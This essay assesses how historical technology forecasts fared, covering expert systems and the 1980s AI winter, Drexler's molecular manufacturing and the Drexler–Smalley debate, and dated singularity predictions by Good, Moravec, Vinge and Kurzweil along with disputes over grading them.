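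That was probably still a bargain for DEC. Assuming each of the 59 cost $150,000 a year, a high figure for the time, the total would be about $9 million, far less than even the lower estimate of the savings. But few companies had a problem as expensive as DEC's. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988, which saved it about $10 million a year. That is an average of $100,000 a year per system, so a system that needed even one full-time specialist might not have paid for itself.

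Investors had seen XCON as proof that the technology would pay off widely. Start-ups sold shells, consulting services and special workstations for Lisp, the main AI programming language. One founder remembered that a new company seemed to appear every week. According to the same textbook, the AI industry, which also included robots and vision systems, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

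Some journalists were more careful. In 1984 an article in Fortune predicted that systems able to routinely outperform human experts would be "much rarer than the hoopla suggests". It also reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought the programs mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

### What governments paid for

**Japan's Fifth Generation project.** In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer, and set up an institute called ICOT. According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, the machines would use many processors in parallel to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

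ICOT did build such machines. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992) praised them for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software, and for the "enormous gains" from parallel processing. But Bibel was judging technical achievements, and the project had raised much larger hopes. It had included work on computers that people could address in ordinary language, and Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan could overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. ICOT largely did what its engineers had set out to do, but it did not produce such computers, and the forecast that frightened other governments was wrong. Feigenbaum, who cofounded three companies, had a financial interest in the public spending he was calling for.

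The American response included the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme that DARPA started in 1983. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers became faster. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the original proposal for broad computing research seemed impossible to sell in Washington, so DARPA's leadership built its pitch to Congress around three military products. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists these as a robotic vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle management software for the Navy.

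The vehicle was the clearest test, since anyone could see whether it drove itself. DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987. Speech recognition went better, but other projects disappointed, and the agency's leaders moved on to high-performance computing. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed, so the programme didn't decline only because the technology fell short.

The vehicle is a good example of a timing error. The programme had also paid for work at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, which Haigh considers an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles. On October 9, 2005, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford drove itself across a desert course in just under seven hours and won a $2 million prize (R&D World, 2025). Self-driving cars now operate in a growing number of cities. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of the programme, calls its results mixed and suggests that many of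 its goals were premature. A skeptic in 1983 would have been right to say that existing methods plus faster computers would not be enough that decade, but wrong to say that no computer would ever drive across a desert.

The Alvey programme, Britain's response to Japan, restored AI funding that the government had cut after the Lighthill report. Official opinion had reversed in about ten years, again partly because of events outside the laboratory. The restored funding doesn't show whether the research succeeded.

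American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium meant to keep the United States competitive. Its most ambitious project was Cyc, led by Doug Lenat. Lenat thought that programs failed outside narrow subjects because they lacked common sense, so he planned to have people encode everyday knowledge by hand. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading.

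This forecast was unusually clear because it included an estimate of the work needed and the result to expect. According to an essay on neonvagabond.xyz, Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and grew to some 30 million assertions. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but 400 people would have put in 2,000 person-years in just five years, so those figures may describe the whole consortium. The predicted breakthrough never came, but Cyc moved to a private company in 1994, as MCC was falling apart, and found paying customers.

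### The "AI winter" panel of 1984

In 1984, near the height of the boom, the main American AI conference held a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. The panel included John McDermott, the creator of XCON. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case for five years later, which he said some people called the "AI Winter".

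| Worst case for 1989 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and turned to other kinds of computing, though speech recognition did well | Mostly right |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere, and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project built working machines, and the government funded it until 1993 | Wrong |
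| Every start-up fails | Hundreds of AI companies were in business in 1988, but the expert-system industry soon collapsed | Too strong, and early |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Many companies cut back, but DEC still had 59 people maintaining its systems in 1989 | Too strong |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Money became scarcer in the United States, but AI funding rose in South Korea | Too strong |
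| Researchers rename their projects | Work on neural networks continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" | Partly right |

The renaming had more than one cause. Haigh says that neural network researchers used other labels because "AI" had come to mean programs that manipulate symbols. Some people in business were avoiding the term before any backlash. An audience member from a Fortune 50 company told the panel that the company's group was trying to drop the term to keep expectations down.

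The table suggests that the scenario got the direction right but exaggerated the extent, which is a weaker conclusion than Haigh's claim that by the end of the decade the apocalypse was happening "just as described". A milder version of the scenario is roughly what happened, but Drew McDermott shouldn't get credit for forecasting it, because he told the audience that he did not think the scenario was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

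The other panelists did make forecasts. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected some expert-system companies to fail. He also thought that government funding would continue and probably grow, but within a few years this was wrong for his own agency. John McDermott correctly predicted that the list of successful systems would soon be much longer. He also argued that disappointed customers would become better informed and keep paying, but many stopped.

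Schank came closest to the eventual explanation. He said that large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, and that many of the new staff had done little more than read a book on AI. He expected the groups to disappoint their employers, who would then blame AI. He had reason to be cautious, because ten years earlier he had told a colleague that he could solve certain problems within a decade, and he admitted to the audience that he hadn't.

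### Why relational databases lasted

Plenty of software disappoints its first customers without losing its market. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and which businesses began buying at about the same time. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, then became impressive prototypes in company and university laboratories. Start-ups with university connections sold both, and pioneers of both won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. Yet relational databases became standard, and the best-known supplier, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful companies.

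Academic origins, skeptical experts and inexperienced start-ups can't by themselves explain why expert systems failed, since databases had all three and succeeded. Three differences between the two technologies seem more important.

The first reason expert systems failed is that they were hard to maintain. Adding a rule can change when other rules apply, so someone who understands the whole set has to check it, which isn't necessary when a clerk adds a customer to a database. The rules also go out of date whenever the business changes, as XCON's did with each new DEC product.

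Buyers of expert systems also struggled to find people who could maintain the rules. They had hoped to save on scarce human experts, but had to hire a new kind of expert at wages the boom had driven up. Databases need specialists too, but someone who learns to run one at a bank can do much the same job at an airline.

Finally, a database is far more general than an expert system. The same product can hold payroll records, hotel bookings or hospital charts, so the supplier can spread the cost of improving it over all its customers. Shells like Emycin were an attempt to make expert systems general in the same way, but the shell was easier to build than the rules, and the rules held most of the value. Rules for blood infections are no use to a company that configures computers.

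Two technologies are too few to show how much each difference mattered, and the differences are easier to see now than they were in 1984. Still, buyers could have asked about all three at the time. Polit, for example, had published DEC's experience with maintenance while the boom was still growing.

*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson 2025) summarizes a different account of the winter from James Hendler, another AI researcher. Hendler blames American funding cuts in the 1970s whose effects took five to ten years to appear, AI researchers who "disowned" expert systems once they worked, and a rapid fall in hardware prices. The first cause is hard to reconcile with the large sums DARPA began spending in 1983. The second has better evidence. At the 1984 panel, Schank dismissed expert systems as mere products derived from AI, and B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University noted that a company might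 study a task in order to build an expert system, find that it understood the task well enough to write a simple program instead, and give AI no credit. If so, the term "AI winter" exaggerates the failure, because some of the successes were not credited to AI.

### The dismissal of neural networks

Many experts were too optimistic about hand-written rules and too pessimistic about neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which became one of the two most widely used in the field, dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Rich wrote that there had been many attempts to build learning programs from random networks, but "none of them have met with any degree of success", so the book would not discuss them further. Its main rival, by Patrick Winston of MIT, didn't mention neural networks, even though Winston specialized in machine learning and computer vision, two subjects they now dominate.

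Rich's claim about the past was too strong, since Rosenblatt's Perceptron had learned to sort simple images. Rich could reasonably have said that neural networks had achieved little of practical use by 1983, but that did not show they would keep failing, and Rich gave no reason why they should. Minsky and Papert had at least given a proof, though it applied only to networks without extra layers.

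The main obstacle was training those extra layers. When a network gives a wrong answer, it isn't obvious which of the middle weights caused the error. In 1986, three years after Rich's book, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a solution called backpropagation. It works backward from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Researchers kept developing such networks through the AI winter. In the 2010s, with much faster computers and far more data, neural networks overtook the other statistical learning methods that had led in image and speech recognition.

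## What became of the promises and fears about nanotechnology?

Nobody has built the machines that made nanotechnology famous, so neither the largest promises about them nor the largest fears have come true. These machines were supposed to make almost any product by putting individual molecules in place, a process now called molecular manufacturing. But chemists, biologists and chip makers have learned to make many useful things on a scale of nanometers (billionths of a meter), and they call that nanotechnology too. Any verdict on the old forecasts therefore depends on which meaning is used. Unlike DEC, which could test the expert system XCON on real orders, the two sides in the nanotechnology debate were arguing about machines that neither could build.

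### Drexler's proposal

K. Eric Drexler was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he first published the idea. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, started from the fact that living cells already build with molecules. A ribosome, for example, follows genetic instructions to link amino acids into a protein. Drexler thought engineers could reach a more general version of this ability in three steps:

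1. Design new proteins that fold into predictable shapes.
2. Use those proteins as parts of machines that hold reactive molecules in chosen positions, so that they bond in the right place.
3. Use those machines to build a second generation out of stiffer materials, able to work without water and at extreme temperatures.

The first step looked doubtful in 1981 because chemists could not predict a natural protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Drexler replied that design should be easier than prediction. Evolution favors proteins that fold reliably, even if chemists can't predict how, but an engineer can choose sequences whose folds are easy to predict. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 1,000 has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds predictably, that leaves 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. The calculation doesn't show how to find them, but Drexler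 listed several ways to make a fold more stable.

Drexler was right about this. In a 1988 note, he pointed to alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch and that was far more stable than natural proteins of similar size. The prediction problem was still unsolved at the time, and reliable prediction for most natural proteins arrived only in 2020, with DeepMind's AlphaFold program.

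Drexler gave no dates for the later steps and warned that it would be foolish to underestimate the effort. He argued that anyone who called the whole plan impossible had to believe that protein design would never work, that proteins could not form complex machines, or that protein machines could not build a second generation of machines. The third claim later became the main point of dispute.

Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) was much bolder. It described the "assembler", which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and controls where and when they react. He expected assemblers to bring pollution-free manufacturing, something close to immortality, and the settlement of the solar system.

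Assemblers would have to work in enormous numbers to make anything large. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 1.6 million years to assemble a gram. Drexler's solution was for assemblers to copy themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one assembler would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler noted that they would run out of raw materials long before that.

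In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described something more like an ordinary factory. Small organic molecules enter at one end, and ten stages of increasingly large machines join them into larger and larger parts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the design would make a product of about a kilogram in about an hour. Such a factory could make parts for another factory, but it would have no free-roaming robots that copy themselves.

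### Grey goo

Drexler had also warned in 1986 that self-copying machines might escape and consume living things, a danger that became known as "grey goo". *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine, brought the fear to a much larger audience. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had become worried after talking to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose forecasts of a singularity relied partly on nanotechnology.

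Joy had liked *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, until physicists persuaded him that the technology might not work, at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999 when a physicist he knew told him that molecular electronics, circuits whose parts are single molecules, had become practical. Joy then made two checkable forecasts. He expected molecular electronics to become "enormously lucrative within this decade", and he thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

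Both forecasts were wrong. The computer industry kept using silicon, and 2020 passed without the breakthrough. The second forecast gave no number, but if "quite likely" meant 70%, its Brier score would be 0.49, almost twice as bad as the score for saying 50%. Joy's reasoning also had a gap, because a switch made from one molecule is little evidence that anyone can build a machine that copies itself.

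The grey goo warning was about what would happen if self-replicating machines existed, so the absence of grey goo doesn't refute it. A better reason to doubt it was that, to spread in the wild, a machine would have to find its own energy and raw materials and make all its own parts, and manufacturers don't need a machine like that. Drexler similarly argued in a 2004 paper that molecular manufacturing did not require self-replicating machines. He still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, so someone might build one deliberately, whereas Joy had written that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident".

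### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University and a winner of the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley said that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. But in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

Smalley gave two reasons, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. The first is that a chemical bond is sensitive to all the atoms nearby, so a robot arm that adds one atom must also control its neighbors. That would take more arms, which are themselves made of atoms and wouldn't fit into a space about a nanometer across. The second is that the atom would bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right spot. Finney (2001), who posted extracts from the article to a mailing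 list, remarked that the article had nothing new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

Drexler answered in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed with three more letters in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003). He wrote that Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to each other. He argued that fingers can't be necessary, because enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them.

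This was a good reply to the 2001 article. Smalley's argument is sound against a machine that grips every atom separately, but if it ruled out all precise molecular construction, it would rule out ribosomes too. But Drexler's own writing had invited the misreading. *Engines of Creation* said that assemblers would place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement, while the 1981 paper was much more careful about the chemistry.

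Smalley then changed his argument. If an assembler worked like an enzyme, he wrote, it would need water, and chemistry in water can't produce steel, copper or a silicon crystal. If it worked without water, it would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes, and how it would detect and correct errors.

Drexler had anticipated part of this in 1981, when he wrote that protein machines would be limited by their need for water and moderate temperatures, which was why he wanted a second generation of machines without those limits. In 2003 he described factories with computers and conveyors but no enzymes. Their machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart except where they were meant to react. He predicted that suitable reactions could run more than a million times a second, as reliably as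 a computer's switches. If two molecules gave the wrong product, engineers could change the positions or the ingredients, or choose something else to make.

In the last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but he said it usually wouldn't be the right one. As molecules react, many atoms move at once, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He expected the reactions that would work reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

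That was Smalley's best objection, and it was at the center of the disagreement. Molecular manufacturing needs enough reliable reactions to make a useful range of products, including the parts of its own machines. Drexler's calculations suggested that there were enough, but Smalley doubted it because he knew as a chemist how reactions go wrong. Neither had the experiments to settle it. Smalley nevertheless wrote that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow.

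Both men had a stake in the debate. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, which he had cofounded to prepare society for such technologies. Smalley was a leading advocate of federal spending on nanoscale research and, according to MIT Technology Review, directed a new $33 million center at Rice. He worried that frightening stories would turn the public against the field. He had recently read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," which may have been true but had no bearing on the chemistry.

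Drexler also quoted Smalley's own rule of thumb back to him: scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

### The 2006 review

Drexler wanted an independent scientific review, and Congress ordered something close to one in December 2003. The law required a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts drifting in a fluid stick together in the right arrangement, was feasible for manufacturing. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) also considered more ambitious systems like Drexler's.

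The committee found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, but simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes, so it becomes impractical for complicated products. If each part has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a product with 10,000 parts has about a 37% chance of having no defects. With 100,000 parts, the chance is less than one in 20,000. Cells avoid this problem by detecting and repairing errors, and a molecular factory would have to do the same.

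The committee neither accepted Drexler's conclusions nor agreed with Smalley's "never". It noted that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many of the key ideas had no experimental support. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, written long before anyone could build such a rocket. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the factories Drexler proposed, or the range of reactions they could use. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

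This was a sound judgment about the evidence, but it gave no probability that anyone could score later. The committee did make one conditional forecast, that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, factories would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. Eight halvings from 90 nanometers give about 0.35 nanometers, roughly the size of an atom. Anyone grading this in 2046 should measure the features, since a label such as "2-nanometer" no longer gives the size of any particular part of a chip.

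### How the word changed its meaning

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had already used it for precision machining in 1974. By 1990 the director of a Cornell laboratory was applying the term to chip making, and an MIT chemist to the synthesis of organic molecules.

The materials-and-chemistry meaning of nanotechnology became dominant after 2000, when the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative. According to the National Research Council, the initiative coordinates research across federal agencies and doesn't award grants itself. The initiative's definition, which the Council reprints, describes nanotechnology as work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers that controls matter on that scale and uses properties that come from being so small. The definition doesn't require an assembler or any other machine.

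Many researchers could therefore adopt the label without changing what they did. *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (Schummer and Baird, 2004) notes that about fifteen years earlier, people would have associated "producing new materials at the nanometer scale" with synthetic chemistry or materials science. By 2004, nanotechnology accounted for as much as 10% of the work in some disciplines. Smalley even applied the new meaning to Drexler's own term, molecular assemblers. He said they had long existed and that "we call them catalysts," according to Preuss's *Nanosecrets of Everyday Things*.

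The older vision still helped the field. Selin (2007), in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology*, argues that definitions based on size lacked appeal, and that speculative claims gave the field excitement and legitimacy. People then redefined the word to cover current work so that the field could start to meet those expectations. The expectations conflicted. Selin (2006) mentions researchers who hoped for better drug delivery, others who expected small machines to eat cancer cells in the bloodstream, and writers who feared grey goo.

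Some of Drexler's supporters thought the change had misled Congress. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that lawmakers had molecular manufacturing in mind when they funded nanotechnology, and a later article there complained that virtually all the money had gone to "far more mundane nanoscale research". The later article's evidence includes a senator's comparison of nanotechnology to building a sculpture atom by atom. The comparison is suggestive, but Smalley's supporters used similar language about materials, so it doesn't show which meaning the senator intended.

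Because the meaning of "nanotechnology" changed, forecasts about it are easy to misgrade. An enthusiast can count sunscreen and computer chips as fulfilling promises that Drexler made about assemblers. A skeptic can cite the missing assemblers as proof that nanotechnology failed, and ignore what chemists achieved under the same name. It is fairer to grade each claim by what its author meant by the word at the time.

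### A trillion dollars by 2015

The most widely repeated forecast about nanotechnology used the newer meaning of the word. In a 2001 report on the field's effects on society, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation projected a worldwide market of more than $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years. Other people soon shortened this to "$1 trillion by 2015". The forecast evidently did not depend on assemblers, since the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* records that Smalley dismissed nanobots in the same report as "an impossible, childish fantasy".

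The total was the sum of estimates for separate industries, some of them supplied by people who worked there. The largest were about $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for semiconductors and $180 billion for pharmaceuticals. The forecast was better than most in this history because it had a number and a deadline, but it had no rule for how much of a product's price to count.

For example, suppose carmakers sell 10 million cars at $30,000 each, and every car has a nanoparticle coating that costs $50 and lets the carmaker charge $200 more.

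| What the grader counts | Value per car | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole car | $30,000 | $300 billion |
| The extra price customers pay | $200 | $2 billion |
| The coating | $50 | $0.5 billion |

All three totals describe the same sales, but the largest is 600 times the smallest.

The published estimates differ in much the same way. Lux Research, a consultancy, counted the full value of products that contained nanotechnology. In a study that the National Science Foundation helped fund, it estimated that their sales passed $1 trillion in 2013, two years earlier than forecast. BCC Research, a market research company, used a much narrower definition and put the market at about $26 billion in 2014. By that measure, the forecast was almost 40 times too high.

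It is also unclear whether computer chips should count as nanotechnology. Manufacturers were already making chip parts smaller than 100 nanometers by the time of the 2006 review, and world semiconductor sales reached about $335 billion in 2015. If chips count, much of the forecast came true because an industry already huge in 2001 kept shrinking its products, as almost everyone expected. But a grader could exclude most chips, arguing that a slightly smaller transistor doesn't rely on any new property of matter.

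The broad count seems closer to what Roco and Bainbridge meant, since their figure for pharmaceuticals covered drugs whose production would depend on nanotechnology. By that count, the forecast was roughly right. But "depend" is a stricter test than "contain", and a car with a nanotechnology coating doesn't depend on the coating. An archive should mark the forecast as ambiguous and record both results. Even a clearly correct forecast would be weak evidence of how much nanotechnology contributed to the economy, because most of the trillion dollars paid for the rest of the product.

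### What exists now

Nanomaterials are the clearest success. Manufacturers put carbon nanotubes in batteries and tiny particles of titanium dioxide in sunscreen. Nanoparticles made of fat-like molecules carry the mRNA in Covid-19 vaccines into cells. But factories make all of these materials with bulk chemistry, mixing vast numbers of molecules without positioning any of them individually.

DNA origami offers more control. Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology introduced it in 2006. A designer takes one long strand of DNA and adds about 200 short strands, each of which sticks to chosen sections of the long one and pulls them together. This folds the long strand into a planned shape around 100 nanometers across. Researchers have since made boxes that open and arms that turn. These structures assemble themselves, though, so errors are harder to avoid in larger ones.

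Protein design has done even better. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and in 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine based on a designed protein particle. Drexler's first step has therefore succeeded. Biologists have also designed proteins with moving parts, but nobody has used them to build the general-purpose machines of his second step.

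Scanning probes, which have extremely sharp tips, come closest to placing atoms the way Drexler's critics imagined. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Those atoms were weakly attached and had to stay extremely cold. The National Research Council describes more durable work, including one experiment that put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon and another that used a probe to drive every step of a simple chemical reaction. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used a probe to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put single atoms back.

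The Osaka experiment shows that "sticky fingers" don't always prevent a tip from releasing an atom. It doesn't show that Drexler was right about factories, because probes handle a few atoms at a time under carefully controlled conditions, while a factory would need trillions of reliable operations every second, using machines that it could also make.

Molecular manufacturing has not been achieved, but nobody has shown that it is impossible. To show that, a critic would need a general physical principle that rules out every design, and Smalley's arguments ruled out only some. There is still plenty of room for doubt, because a design can obey the laws of physics and be too difficult or expensive to build. Forty-five years after Drexler's paper, there is not even a prototype of his second generation of machines.

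Drexler's supporters can fairly reply that governments spent very little on trying, so the lack of results is weaker evidence than a large, well-funded failure would be. But Drexler also wrote in 2003 that, in a competitive world, it would amount to "unilateral disarmament" for the United States not to develop molecular manufacturing. In the 23 years since, neither the United States nor any rival has developed it.

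## How have predictions of a singularity and other long-range forecasts scored?

None of the best-known forecasts of a singularity has come true. Those with deadlines before 2026 were wrong, but the most famous deadlines, 2029 and 2045, are still ahead. Other long-range forecasts have done better, but graders disagree so widely that it is hard to say how much better. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave himself 86% for a set of forecasts from one of his books. Volunteers gave forecasts from the same book 42%, and a stricter reviewer gave a different set 7%.

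### Dated forecasts of a singularity

I. J. Good set out the core argument for a singularity in 1959. He wrote that once a machine is good enough to design a better machine, people can have it do so, and an "explosion" will follow. Muehlhauser quotes four forecasts that Good made between 1959 and 1970.

In the 1959 report, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, ending in 1989. The guess was conditional on it happening within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. Nobody can show that prediction to be wrong until 2059.

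In 1962 Good argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had been human for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this last machine and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

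The weak point in Good's 1962 forecast is the lizard, because he had no method for building one and no way to estimate how long finding a method would take. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites the forecast as an example of a date based only on the forecaster's feelings.

Good's 1965 forecast was more cautious. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, by the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994, in only 11 years.

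The roboticist Hans Moravec had a more systematic method. He estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer power until it reached that level. If computers must become *R* times more powerful and their power doubles every *d* years, the wait is

*d* × log₂*R*

For example, a millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, or 30 years if each doubling takes 18 months. If the brain is ten times more powerful than estimated, the wait grows by only five years. The method is attractive because even a rough guess about the brain gives a fairly precise date, though only for the hardware. Armstrong and Sotala point out that such arguments work only if the forecaster can show that AI needs no new insights, and that many forecasters skip this step.

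Moravec made two of the three forecasts of human-level AI found for the years 1971 to 1992. The computer scientist David Waltz made the third, and he also extrapolated from hardware trends. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, quotes Moravec as writing in 1988 that he was confident of computers "with humanlike abilities by around 2010", which proved wrong. The website is useful for finding forecasts but not for estimating how often they succeed, because it collects failed and open forecasts and leaves out successful ones. It also attributes the disputed "three to eight years" quotation to Minsky.

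Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did much to popularize the word "singularity". In a 1993 essay he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He too relied on the growth of computer hardware, but he described several routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI, large computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. Vinge was right that it would not arrive before 2005, so his forecast has held up better than Good's. His window closes in 2030, four years from now.

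Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. His other main prediction is a singularity in 2045, when people will merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), he still stands by the forecast.

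Kurzweil argues that biological evolution, technology and computing follow one accelerating curve, on which each advance speeds up the next. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics article that a Croatian newspaper reprinted, says Kurzweil reasoned in 1999 that AGI would arrive once machines could perform a trillion operations a second, which he expected in 2029. This retelling can't give his full condition, because an American government supercomputer had already passed that speed by 1997.

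| Forecast | Date given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1959): a really useful artificial brain | About 1972–1989 | Wrong |
| Good (1962): a machine that designs better machines | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| Good (1970): an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Wrong |
| Moravec (1988): computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Wrong |
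| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open, and depends on the version of the test |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good's 1965 forecast is the only one in the table with anything like a probability, so there is no way to judge how well calibrated these forecasters were. Scoring the Turing test forecast requires a rule about who the judges are and how long they may ask questions, because language models can already fool many people in a few minutes of typed chat, which is much easier than fooling experts who can ask questions for hours.

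Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date while it went from 30 years away to three, which is unusual, but he has postponed his forecast about life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this in 2029, and Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that he now says 2032. The goal was ten years away in 2001, 13 in 2016 and six in 2026. He also claimed in 2001 that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year, but in the United States it was rising by about 0.2 years.

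### Grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil deserves credit for making many predictions with dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has one chapter on 2009 and another on 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published in October 2010, he reviewed the 147 predictions he counted for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong, according to the blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy*. The first two categories make up the 86% that his admirers often quote. The blogger, also a futurist, had graded his own forecasts and rated 88% correct or essentially correct.

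Stuart Armstrong thought someone else should do the grading. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from two online forums to grade them. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they liked on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. One graded all 172 and another only ten.

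*Assessing Kurzweil* set grading rules that were lenient in some ways and strict in others. It gave Kurzweil two extra years, counting predictions that came true by the end of 2011, and told graders not to penalize obvious predictions. But it also told them to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction, and not to give vague wording the benefit of the doubt.

Of the 531 grades, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". Volunteers on another website, Youtopia, followed nearly the same instructions but chose which statements to grade. They were harsher, with 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side.

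Some of the disagreement was about how to count predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two statements. One grader marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two even though intelligent roads hadn't arrived. He would have scored zero out of one if the two statements had been counted as a single claim.

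A prediction with several parts can also score higher or lower depending on how many parts the grader requires to be right. Kurzweil predicted that cables would be disappearing and that printers, keyboards, microphones and displays would communicate by short-range wireless. Armstrong called this weakly true because wireless devices had become more common. A critic called it false because most displays and printers still had cables. Suppose a forecaster makes claims with four independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right. A grader who scores the parts separately will give about 70%, while one who requires all four to be right will give 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

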